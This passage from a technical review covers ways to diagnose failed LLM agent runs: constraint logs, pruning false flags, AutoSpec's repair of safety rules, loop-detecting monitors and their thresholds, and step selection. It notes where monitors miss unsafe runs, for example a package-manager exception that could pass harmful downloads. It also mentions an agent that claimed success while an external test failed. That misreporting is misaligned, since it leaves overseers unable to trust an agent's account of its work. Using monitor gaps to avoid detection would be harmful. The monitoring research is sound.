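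The contract prompts produced no valid answer for many packages, and Han found that these were concentrated among the true violations. Of the 768 packages that still contained the decisive record, the prompt with contracts alone produced no valid answer for 102. If all 102 were violations, it missed 27% of the 384 violations it should have found. A higher token limit might recover some of them, since the limit was 4,096 for this prompt and 65,536 for the general prompt. Both contract prompts fell short of the standard for valid answers that Han set in advance, so the comparison is formally inconclusive.

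A contract is also of little use when the system doesn't keep the right records. Han applied the contracts to 156 runs from TraceElephant, the benchmark of failed runs described earlier, and the records did not support a violation in any of them. In 147 runs the records left every question unresolved, and in the other nine they only ruled out a narrow kind of routing failure. Some of these runs may have failed for reasons outside the four mechanisms, but a developer who applied such contracts to ordinary logs should expect many unknowns. Better logging would help, since in another of Han's tests a model with the general prompt identified 26% of 288 broken mechanisms from the agents' public outputs, and 63% when it could also read internal records.

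Contracts don't remove off-cause flags. A flag on the double-counted news story would be correct even though the team gave the right answer.

### Pruning constraints before judging

AgentRx has an optional pruning stage, in which a language model deletes suspect constraints before judging begins. Barke and colleagues offer this stage as a remedy for cases like the Flash run with the unreachable endpoint.

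The stage deletes whole constraints along with all their flags, including any correct ones. This works well when a constraint has lost a condition and repeats the same error, but if a constraint is right nine times out of ten, most of the flags deleted with it are correct.

The effect of pruning on AgentRx is unknown because Barke and colleagues don't compare results with and without it or report how many constraints it removes. The closest measurements come from static analysis, in which software searches program code for bugs without running it. Static analysis tools are known for raising many false alarms, and several groups have used language models to filter them out.

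*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests a filter called Evident on 40 warnings about confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. A language model writes a harness, which is code that sets up the suspect part of a program for analysis. An existing analysis tool, Eva, then checks whether the warning holds. With GPT-5.5, Evident kept all 40 real bugs and removed 102 of the false alarms, which raised the share of warnings that were about real bugs from 20% to 41%. The test included only 40 bugs, so the result is still consistent with Evident wrongly removing up to about 7% of real bugs.

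If AgentRx's pruning worked as well as Evident, and 304 of the 356 flags that DeepSeek-V3.2's constraints raised on the retail runs were false, about 110 false flags would remain beside the 52 correct ones. AgentRx's pruning may do worse than Evident because it relies on a model's judgment of each constraint, without a tool like Eva to test it.

In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 filtered static analysis warnings, leaving a false positive rate of 23.0% when they worked from a single prompt and 6.3% when they worked as agents. Weaker models did not consistently benefit from working as agents. The filtering was most reliable for injection flaws, where a reviewer can trace how data moves through the program. For weaknesses that required an understanding of a policy, more false alarms remained and the risk of discarding a real problem was substantially greater. Many of AgentRx's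 constraints come from policies, so violations of them may be among the harder flags to filter safely.

A filter also needs a default for when it fails. The security tool in *QASecClaw* (2026) keeps a whole batch of warnings if the call to the language model fails, times out or returns an answer in the wrong format. AgentRx's semantic checks, which run at an earlier stage, raise no flag when the evidence is unclear. Both defaults make sense, since a check needs clear evidence to report a violation, but a failed review is no reason to delete a violation already reported with evidence.

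### Repairing a rule from its mistakes

A developer can correct a faulty rule instead of deleting it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, automate this for safety rules that block dangerous actions by agents. Their system, AutoSpec, starts with rules written by experts and runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It adds a condition or an exception to narrow a rule that flags a safe run, and drops a condition or adds an alternative to broaden the rules when they miss an unsafe run.

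The conditions come from a library of 16 to 24 predicates, which are yes/no tests of an event, such as whether it involves a system file. AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, to find a small combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe runs from the wrongly flagged safe ones. It then tries the resulting edits on all the labelled runs and keeps the best.

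Ma and colleagues follow one rule through both kinds of repair, on 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs:

1. The initial rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software.
2. AutoSpec finds that the predicate for package managers distinguishes these scripts, and it adds an exception for them. Precision rises to 75%.
3. The rule still misses one unsafe script, which reads login credentials and sends them to an outside server. The script does this through a separate process, so the network predicate does not detect the call.
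4. AutoSpec adds a second branch for events that combine reading credentials with contacting an external host.

The repaired rule is:

flag = (network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and contacts an external host)

The exception could let real attacks through, because a package manager can also download harmful software and the first branch no longer flags it. AutoSpec can repair this only after someone labels a run in which such a download happens.

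Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on agents that execute code and on simulated household robots. The table compares the experts' original rules with AutoSpec and with a version of AutoSpec that ranks predicates by simple coverage statistics instead of using logic learning.

| Domain | Rules | Safe runs flagged | Unsafe runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Experts' rules | 31 | 1 |
| Code | Without logic learning | 0 | 26 |
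| Code | AutoSpec | 2 | 0 |
| Robots | Experts' rules | 0 | 35 |
| Robots | Without logic learning | 0 | 26 |
| Robots | AutoSpec | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules were too broad for code and too narrow for robots. On the robot runs, AutoSpec caught 32 more unsafe runs than the original rules did but raised four false flags. Without logic learning, it raised no false flags on the code runs but missed 26 unsafe ones, compared with one missed by the original rules.

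These results probably overstate how well AutoSpec works. Ma and colleagues describe the test runs as separate from those used to refine the rules, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so the two sets must overlap. In another experiment, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and was tested on the other 30%. Precision was 100% for code and 80% for robots, and recall was 92% and 89%. The safe code runs were also unusually easy to recognise, because the prompts that generated them were designed to avoid triggering the security predicates.

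The method suits constraints that apply to many runs, such as the shop's confirmation rule. It can't repair the T-shirt check, which applies to one step of one run. It also needs labels for whether an agent broke the rule, and the run's outcome can't replace them because agents often break rules in runs that succeed.

### Comparing flags with normal operation

Labels take a lot of work to produce, but most organisations have plenty of records from periods when nothing was wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, use such records to diagnose cloud services, which consist of many small programs that call one another. The signals are measurements such as memory use, log entries and response times. Although these systems are not agents, the problem is similar because a fault in one program causes symptoms in others,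 and a language model has to find the source among many flags.

The standard method flags a measurement v if it lies more than three standard deviations from its recent mean:

|v − μ| / σ > 3

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation over a few minutes around the incident. Lee and colleagues examined this method on a banking system with 136 incidents. The component that caused the fault was among the flagged candidates in 99% of incident windows, but it had the largest anomaly score in only 8%.

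Many of the competing signals were routine. One memory measurement rose and fell every five minutes as the software cleared unused data. The five minutes before an incident did not capture the full range of this cycle, so σ was too small and the method flagged the measurement in 97% of fault-free windows. Even if the method also flagged it in every incident, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.03. The log search also flagged routine messages about this memory clearing in 82% to 87% of fault-free windows, because they contained search terms such as "failure".

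The correction has two parts. The first is to calculate μ and σ from the whole fault-free period, which reduced the false positive rate of the memory measurement from 97% to 4%. The second is to count how often each signal s fires when nothing is wrong:

r(s) = share of fault-free windows in which s exceeds its threshold

The software shows the diagnosing model this frequency next to each flagged measurement and log message. It also ranks the components by their rarest flagged measurement, using the anomaly score only to break ties. The top-ranked component was the true cause in two thirds of the banking incidents.

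The new prompt also improved the final diagnoses. On three datasets, the small model Qwen3-4B gave a completely correct answer for about 4% of incidents with the older kind of prompt and 20% with the new one. Further training on its own correct and incorrect reasoning raised this to 33%.

Reordering the flags is safer than deleting them. A faulty component moves down the list if its signals often fire, but the model can still choose it. Rare signals can also be misleading. In one incident, a service that was not the cause ranked above the faulty machine. The service's signals were just as rare in normal operation as the machine's and deviated far more, but the trained model still chose the machine.

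The profile needs enough history. When Lee and colleagues cut the banking system's fault-free record from 1,269 windows to 10, accuracy fell by 29.1 percentage points. With the shorter record, more than a quarter of the flagged measurements appeared never to be flagged in normal operation, compared with 0.5% with the full record. About half a day of history was enough to limit the average accuracy loss across three systems to 3.4 points.

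For agents, the equivalent would be to check each constraint against successful runs and record how often it fires. Rules that agents often break in successful runs would move far down the list. A developer would need a fair number of successful runs. If a constraint never fires in 10 of them, its long-term rate of firing in such runs could still be as high as 26%. If it never fires in 100, the limit is about 3%.

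A successful run may still contain errors that the agent recovered from. A constraint on authentication might therefore fire often in successful runs and still point to the cause of a failure when the agent doesn't recover. AgentRx's dynamic constraints are also hard to judge by past runs, because a check written for one run has no history.

### Where to set the threshold

Some checks produce a score, and a developer can reduce false flags by raising the score needed for a flag. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of doing this in *Automata from Agent Traces*, using runs by SWE-agent, a coding agent. From past runs they built an automaton, a map with one state for each kind of action, such as searching or editing, and a link wherever one action had followed another. A monitor replays a new run on this map and calculates its cycle rate, a measure of how much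 the agent loops. Failed runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones.

The table shows how the monitor performed at four thresholds. The last column follows from the other figures and the agent's failure rate of 84.3%.

| Cycle rate needed for a flag | Precision (%) | Failed runs caught (%) | Successful runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 72 |
| 0.842 | 90.5 | 65.3 | 37 |
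| 0.917 | 95.6 | 38.9 | 10 |
| 0.957 | 100 | 11.3 | 0 |

A precision of 86.4% is only slightly higher than the failure rate of 84.3%, which is the precision one would get by flagging every run and so catching every failure. At the lowest threshold, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Lowering the threshold from 0.842 to 0.750 adds flags of which only about 75% are correct, a smaller share than if one had picked runs at random.

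The highest threshold raised no false alarms, but it missed almost nine in ten failures. The test set contained only about 63 successful runs, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 5%.

Cho and colleagues recommend the highest threshold for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, and the lowest for alerting a person. Resetting a run that would have succeeded destroys useful work. Intervention is worthwhile only if:

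odds that a flagged run will fail > harm of stopping a good run / benefit of stopping a bad one

If stopping a good run does 20 times as much harm as stopping a bad one does good, precision has to exceed 95%, and only the two highest thresholds are that precise. A person who receives an alert can look at the run before stopping it, so a false alarm does less harm.

Flags used for diagnosis can have lower precision than flags that trigger automatic intervention, because the run has already failed and a false flag can't interrupt good work. A missed flag can also leave the judge without evidence it needs. False flags still have to be limited, because they take time to read and may mislead the judge. Judges often accept claims that they could have disproved.

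The automaton's figures measure how well the monitor separates failed runs from successful ones. They can't determine the best threshold for diagnosis, which depends on how well the monitor separates the critical step from the other steps.

AgentRx's checks report only whether the agent satisfied a constraint, so they have no score to adjust. The three-way marking of criteria could serve a similar purpose. Software that can block a tool call might act only on clear failures, while a log used for later diagnosis could also include unclear cases, labelled as such.

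## What is the smallest set of signals that diagnosis needs?

A filter checks flags or constraints one at a time, but a judge reads the whole log, and the value of each flag depends on what other evidence the judge has. In the February version of their study, Barke and colleagues noted that weak or false signals can mislead AgentRx. They left it to future work to find "the smallest set of high-quality signals" that separates true failures from noisy flags.

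Separating true failures from false ones is not quite enough for diagnosis, because most true failures in a long run are not critical. The accuracy of the judge's final answer is a more useful target.

### Stating the question precisely

A signal can be a single constraint, a family of similar constraints or some other aid, such as the taxonomy checklist. Let acc(X) be the judge's accuracy when it receives the trajectory and a set of signals X, and let acc* be the highest accuracy that any set of the available signals achieves. Given a tolerance ε, the problem is to find the smallest set M for which

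acc(M) ≥ acc* − ε

No smaller set reaches this floor, so removing any member of M leaves accuracy more than ε below the best. Without the floor, a single useful signal would qualify as a minimal set even if it left most failures undiagnosed. We compare M with the best set rather than the full one because extra signals can lower accuracy, as the February log did on Magentic-One.

A dynamic constraint written for one run cannot be part of a reusable set. The set has to include the constraint's family instead, such as all constraints that compare a number in the agent's message with a tool's output.

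Testing every possible set of signals is impractical because 20 signals can form 1,048,576 sets. At 5 cents per judgment, the price of AgentRx's baseline judge, trying each set once on all 170 benchmark runs would cost about $9 million.

### Why ranking signals one by one fails

Measuring each signal alone and keeping the best ones does not reliably find the smallest set that diagnosis needs. For example, suppose that three checks run on 100 failed trajectories, and that the judge finds the critical step exactly when at least one check flags it.

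- A recount of tool outputs flags the critical step in 40 runs.
- A second recount, worded differently, flags it in 35 of those same 40 runs.
- A confirmation check flags it in 20 runs. It is independent of the recounts, so it catches 8 of the 40 runs that the first recount catches and 12 of the 60 that it misses.

| Checks in the set | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First recount | 40 |
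| Second recount | 35 |
| Confirmation | 20 |
| Both recounts | 40 |
| First recount and confirmation | 52 |
| Second recount and confirmation | 48 |
| All three | 52 |

The two recounts are the best individual checks, but together they do no better than the first recount alone. Replacing the second recount with the weakest check adds 12 correct diagnoses.

Starting from the full set and testing each removal separately can also mislead. Removing the first recount loses four correct diagnoses and removing the second loses none, so with a tolerance of five points, both look dispensable. But once the second is gone, removing the first loses 32 correct diagnoses and leaves only 20. A developer therefore has to measure again after each removal.

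False flags make redundancy worse, because a judge may count two recounts that misread the same message as separate evidence against an innocent step.

Sharma and colleagues counted 723 violations in AgentPex's audit of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 449 of them were violations of one rule, the ban on combining text with a tool call. The agent broke this rule in 128 of 140 runs, so a violation of it can do little to explain why a particular run failed. Dropping the rule would shorten the logs by 62%.

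A check that covers a different kind of failure can add much more. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a detector that caught 60% of failing runs alone and 96% with an added coverage check. Neither version raised a false alarm on 63 sound runs. On 120 later runs, the coverage check raised the share of failing runs caught from 54% to 93%. These figures measure how well the detector identifies failing runs, which is easier than finding the step that caused the failure.

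### Removing whole groups of constraints

Barke and colleagues came closest to testing which signals diagnosis needs when they removed groups of constraints from AgentRx. In the February version, they tried global constraints alone and dynamic constraints alone on the 29 τ-bench runs, with three rounds of judging.

| Constraints | Step accuracy (%) | Category accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 25.3 |
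| Global only | 41.4 | 28.7 |
| Dynamic only | 43.7 | 36.8 |
| Both | 48.3 | 39.1 |

The groups partly overlap. Separately, they add 9.2 and 11.5 points of step accuracy, but together they add 16.1 rather than 20.7.

The smallest set depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. Removing the global constraints from the full set lowers step accuracy by 4.6 points, and removing the dynamic ones lowers it by 6.9. The dynamic constraints are therefore enough if a loss of five points is acceptable, but the judge needs both groups if the limit is three. The 4.6 points amount to four judgments out of 87, so another sample of runs could easily change the answer.

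The smallest set also may not be the cheapest. A developer with a small budget might keep only the reusable global constraints, which provide 57% of the gain in step accuracy.

A second ablation removed the semantic checks and kept the programmatic ones. Step accuracy was 32.2% for the judge without a log, 36.8% with programmatic checks alone, and 41.4% with both kinds. Programmatic checks alone thus provided half of the gain in step accuracy and two thirds of the gain in category accuracy. Barke and colleagues did not test semantic checks alone, so the programmatic checks might add nothing when semantic checks are also present.

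These results cannot be combined with those in the table to find the best group overall, because the semantic ablation used step-by-step generation, while the full-system scores in the table match those for one-shot generation with the checklist.

Some useful signals, such as synthetic worked examples, contain no information about the run. When Barke and colleagues added these examples to the judge's prompt, step accuracy with the log rose only from 47.1% to 49.4%, but category accuracy rose from 37.9% to 46.0%. A developer willing to lose up to five points of accuracy could leave the examples out when looking for the step, but would need them to identify the type of failure.

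### The checklist, the log or both

The later version of the study covers more domains, and the combination that gave GPT-5 its highest step accuracy varied by domain. On τ-bench and RelWork, no combination beat the log alone. The checklist alone did best on Flash, and the checklist with a one-shot log did best on Magentic-One.

The log helped most on τ-bench, where it added 12.8 points. In the February version, the checklist alone did not change either accuracy score there. On Flash, the checklist beat the log by only one judgment out of 126, and on Magentic-One, adding the checklist gained only two out of 132. The results therefore support using a log on τ-bench and RelWork much more strongly than they support any particular set of signals on Flash or Magentic-One.

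The same comparison with o3 as the judge gives a different set of winners. Each cell shows step accuracy, then category accuracy, in per cent.

| Domain | Neither | Log | Checklist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29.1 / 32.5 | 27.4 / 35.0 | 29.9 / 31.6 | 34.2 / 41.0 |
| Flash | 61.9 / 50.0 | 65.9 / 50.0 | 60.3 / 54.8 | 69.8 / 55.6 |
| RelWork | 52.6 / 52.6 | 54.8 / 44.4 | 45.9 / 43.7 | 54.8 / 46.7 |
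| Magentic-One | 34.1 / 43.2 | 33.3 / 43.9 | 31.1 / 43.9 | 33.3 / 41.7 |

On τ-bench, the log alone slightly lowered o3's step accuracy and the checklist alone barely changed it, but together they raised it by five points. A developer who tested each aid separately and kept only those that clearly helped would have discarded both. The log's flags may supply candidate steps that the checklist then helps o3 test. For category accuracy on RelWork, o3 needed neither aid and did best without them.

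The checklist alone lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's category accuracy on Flash from 35.7% to 27.8%, but raised GPT-5's from 58.7% to 62.7%. A set of signals chosen with one judge can therefore be a bad choice for another.

The judging procedure also affects accuracy. When GPT-5 chose the category before the step, it found the critical step in 85.0% of Flash judgments without a log, a higher rate than with any of the combinations above. Researchers comparing signals have to keep the order of the questions fixed, or they may attribute a gain to a signal when it came from the prompt.

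### Passing fewer steps to the judge

Software can shorten the trajectory instead of the log. Wang, Sun and colleagues reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) and found that attribution methods commonly narrow the possibilities before a final judgment. Some start with competing explanations, others with a part of the run or the type of failure.

DuoTrace narrows the steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, designed it to find steps that look unlike those of successful runs. It works as follows:

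1. A language model attempts tasks from several benchmarks, and software keeps only the runs whose outcomes it can verify as correct.
2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress the steps of these runs and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar steps badly.
3. DuoTrace arranges a failed run as a tree, in which each step is linked to the steps it invoked. It measures how badly the network reconstructs each step and how unusual the step's token use is.
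4. It keeps the most suspicious 20% of steps, along with the step that invoked each one and the steps that each one invoked directly. The judge receives these in their original order, with the task.

The ranking score for a step v is:

score(v) = Z(v) + α × max(0, Z(v) − Z(parent of v))

Z(v) is the step's anomaly in standard deviations from the run's average, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term raises the rank of steps that are much more anomalous than the step that invoked them. The step where an error starts should therefore rank above later steps that inherit it.

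The researchers tested DuoTrace on the 184 runs of Who&When with four models prompted directly and two attribution frameworks. The frameworks were ECHO, which organises the context in a hierarchy, and CORRECT, which reuses patterns from earlier failures.

| Judge | Step accuracy, full run (%) | Step accuracy, DuoTrace selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.3 | 29.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.3 | 28.8 |
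| Qwen3.5-plus | 31.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| ECHO | 35.9 | 41.3 |
| CORRECT | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Every judge improved, by an average of 7.7 points. On the longer, hand-crafted runs, Qwen3.5-plus used about 73% fewer tokens. Three simpler filters kept the same number of steps but did worse. One chose steps at random, one looked for words such as "error", and one took the first steps of the run. The improvement therefore depends on which steps the judge sees as well as how many.

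Zhang and colleagues tested CORRECT with several shares of steps, and accuracy was highest with a 20% share on both parts of Who&When. They chose that setting using the same runs on which they reported results, so the results may be slightly inflated. But DuoTrace also helped on benchmarks whose formats it was not trained on. On one of these, RealWorld, CORRECT's step accuracy rose from 9.4% to 22.9%.

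The labelled step was among the top 20% in 91% of the 58 hand-crafted runs, but CORRECT named it in only 31%. In at least 35 runs, the judge was given the right step and chose another, so a better selection of steps could not have fixed these cases.

DuoTrace's ranking put the labelled step in the top 20% of steps in 98% of the 126 algorithm-generated runs. These runs are short, and in a ten-step run the top 20% is two steps. Picking one of those two at random would be right 49% of the time, and five of the six judges were right less often than that on these runs. Testing DuoTrace's ranking without a judge would show how much the judge adds.

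DuoTrace measures how unusual a step is, not whether it caused the failure, so it may keep a harmless but unusual step and drop a mistaken one that looks routine. The search for the wrong class that caused the Matplotlib run to fail might have looked routine in this way. An automatic relevance rating could have a similar weakness. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a language model read complete failed runs and rated how relevant each turn was to the outcome. The turns it rated relevant were few and tended to come late, whereas the decisive steps that Shen and colleagues found by re-running coding agents mostly came early. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but a filter that relied on visible relevance could keep the symptoms of a failure and discard its cause.

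*DeFA* handles long runs more cautiously. Its judge receives the full text of the candidate steps and a summary of every segment of the run, so a summary may still contain evidence of a step that the filter missed.

### When reading more helps

The results of *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, however, seem to show that reading more evidence can improve diagnosis. Judges of long records did better when prompted to look for evidence they had not yet read. On TRAIL, a set of 148 coding and research runs with a median of 100,000 tokens, four turns of searching raised Opus 4.8's weighted F1 score from 0.482 to 0.543, as the evidence it had read grew from 20,000 to 24,000 tokens. When the prompt only asked it to reconsider its answer, it read about 21,000 tokens and scored 0.488.

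Even the searching judge read only about a quarter as much text as the median record contains. Both studies therefore favour selective reading, but DuoTrace selects the steps before the judge begins, whereas the searching judge makes its own selection and can go back for a step that its first explanation did not require. Fixing the selection in advance takes less compute, but a judge that can reopen the record is less affected by a filter's mistakes.

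### Merging findings from several sources

PROBE, a system for helping software engineering agents recover from failed runs, reduces evidence by merging it. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the records of a run into six kinds: numerical measurements, logs, the order of events, the agent's apparent intentions, the state of its tools and environment, and any verdict from an external test. Each kind has its own detectors. For example, PROBE looks for measurements far from the median and groups repeated errors in the logs by features such as the tool and the error message.

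PROBE then converts every finding to a common format that records the event or condition it concerns (its anchor), its source, its time range, its severity and a link to the evidence. It merges findings that share an anchor or a time, or that have similar content. The merged record lists which sources agree and which conflict. If an agent reports success but the external test fails, PROBE keeps both findings in the record because the contradiction is useful evidence.

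In one run, an agent had to repair a cloud service whose registration page could not reach a component called user-service. The log recorded a failed connection, the environment's state showed that two port numbers did not match, and the external test showed that the problem remained. None of these findings contained the whole explanation, but PROBE combined them to conclude that the port was misconfigured and that the agent had submitted its work without checking the connection.

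Merging also removes some of the redundancy in a violation log, since three reports of one failed call become one record. But PROBE treats agreement between sources as support, and the sources may not be independent. If a log and an event history both contain the same error message, their agreement adds no further support.

Zhao and colleagues tested PROBE on 257 failed runs in software repair, business workflows and cloud operations. Two engineers had labelled each run with one of six causes. The comparison methods used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to summarise traces from LangSmith and AgentOps, two tools for inspecting agent runs.

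| Setting | Runs | PROBE, correct cause (%) | Better of the two summaries, correct cause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 102 | 83.3 | 29.4 |
| Business workflows | 106 | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| Cloud operations | 49 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| All | 257 | 65.4 | 21.8 |

The summaries are a weak baseline, because always naming the most common cause, insufficient validation, would have been right in 83 of the 257 runs (32%), well above the score of either summary. PROBE diagnosed 81 of those 83 runs correctly, but only half of the other 174. It identified 6 of the 26 runs in which the agent kept retrying without progress.

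The study compares complete systems, so it can't show whether the gain came from the detectors, the merging or the form of the diagnosis. A version that passed the same findings to the model unmerged would isolate the effect of merging. Removing one kind of record at a time would be a first step toward finding a minimal set. PROBE's score also concerns the cause of a failure rather than the critical step.

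AgentScope's final judge also receives every candidate violation. Bi and colleagues chose this design so that the system would not settle on one violation too early. It preserves weak but independent evidence, though it gives the judge a longer list to review.

### An experiment on individual constraints

None of AgentRx's ablations removes individual constraints. They remove all global constraints, all semantic checks or the whole log, so a group that seems useful may contain one valuable constraint and a dozen that do nothing. DuoTrace removes steps rather than constraints, and neither system's evaluation varies the number of false flags. An experiment on the minimal set could use AgentRx's benchmark in the following way:

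1. Sort the constraints into about 20 families that make sense in every domain, such as "the agent used a value that appears in no earlier message". Families that depend on a written policy would not transfer to Flash or Magentic-One.
2. Generate the flags once and save them. Each version of the log then differs only in which families it includes, and not in what a language model happened to write that day.
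3. Have people mark the saved flags as correct or false. Then add false flags at known rates, on steps where the annotators found no failure, with wording and evidence like those of real flags.
4. Choose a set on three domains by removing one family at a time and measuring again after each removal. Because two weak signals can work well together, also try restoring pairs of removed families.
5. Test the chosen set on the fourth domain, and repeat until each domain has been held out once.

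Each family of checks should add its own false flags to the log. If each of 20 families adds an average of 0.4 false flags per run, the full log will contain an average of eight. In DeepSeek-V3.2's logs, about that many flags per retail run matched no annotated failure. Lower rates of 0.2, 0.05 and zero would show how the answer changes as the checks improve. The false flags should be scattered in some versions and copies of one mistake in others.

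The main result would be a graph of step accuracy in the held-out domain against the number of families, with one curve for each rate of false flags. With no false flags, the curve would probably rise and then flatten as new families repeat information the judge already has. With many false flags, it might peak and then fall. For each rate, the smallest set is the one at the first point where the curve comes within ε of its peak. The experiment should also count how many diagnoses each family corrects and how many it spoils.

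A signal can seem informative merely because it reveals where the labels tend to fall. Two controls would guard against this. One is a rule that picks a step by position alone, such as always the last one, and the other is a log with flags at typical positions but no real findings. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* gives an example in which the agents failed by leaving something out. Telling the judge that the decisive step in such a run is the point where the agent gives up raised its accuracy to 85% on one set of runs and to 31% on another, without any new evidence about the runs.

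The judging would be affordable, at about $1,800 per round. Removing 20 families one at a time requires at most 210 versions of the log, and judging 170 runs with each version would cost 5 cents a judgment. Longer logs would raise the cost somewhat, and testing more judges or more rates of false flags would multiply it.

The number of labelled runs is a harder limit. Suppose that removing a family changes 10% of diagnoses from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Detecting this five-point loss with 80% probability would take about 470 runs, almost three times as many as the benchmark has. In a held-out domain of 40 runs, a statistically significant result would require at least six diagnoses to change, even if all of them changed in the same direction. The benchmark could therefore reveal large redundancies, but it could not determine whether the loss from removing a family stays within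 five points.

If a set of signals chosen on three domains also worked on the fourth, developers could use it without labelling failures of their own. Otherwise, each team would have to choose a set from its own runs. At the pace of AgentRx's annotators, labelling 470 failures would take about 172 hours.
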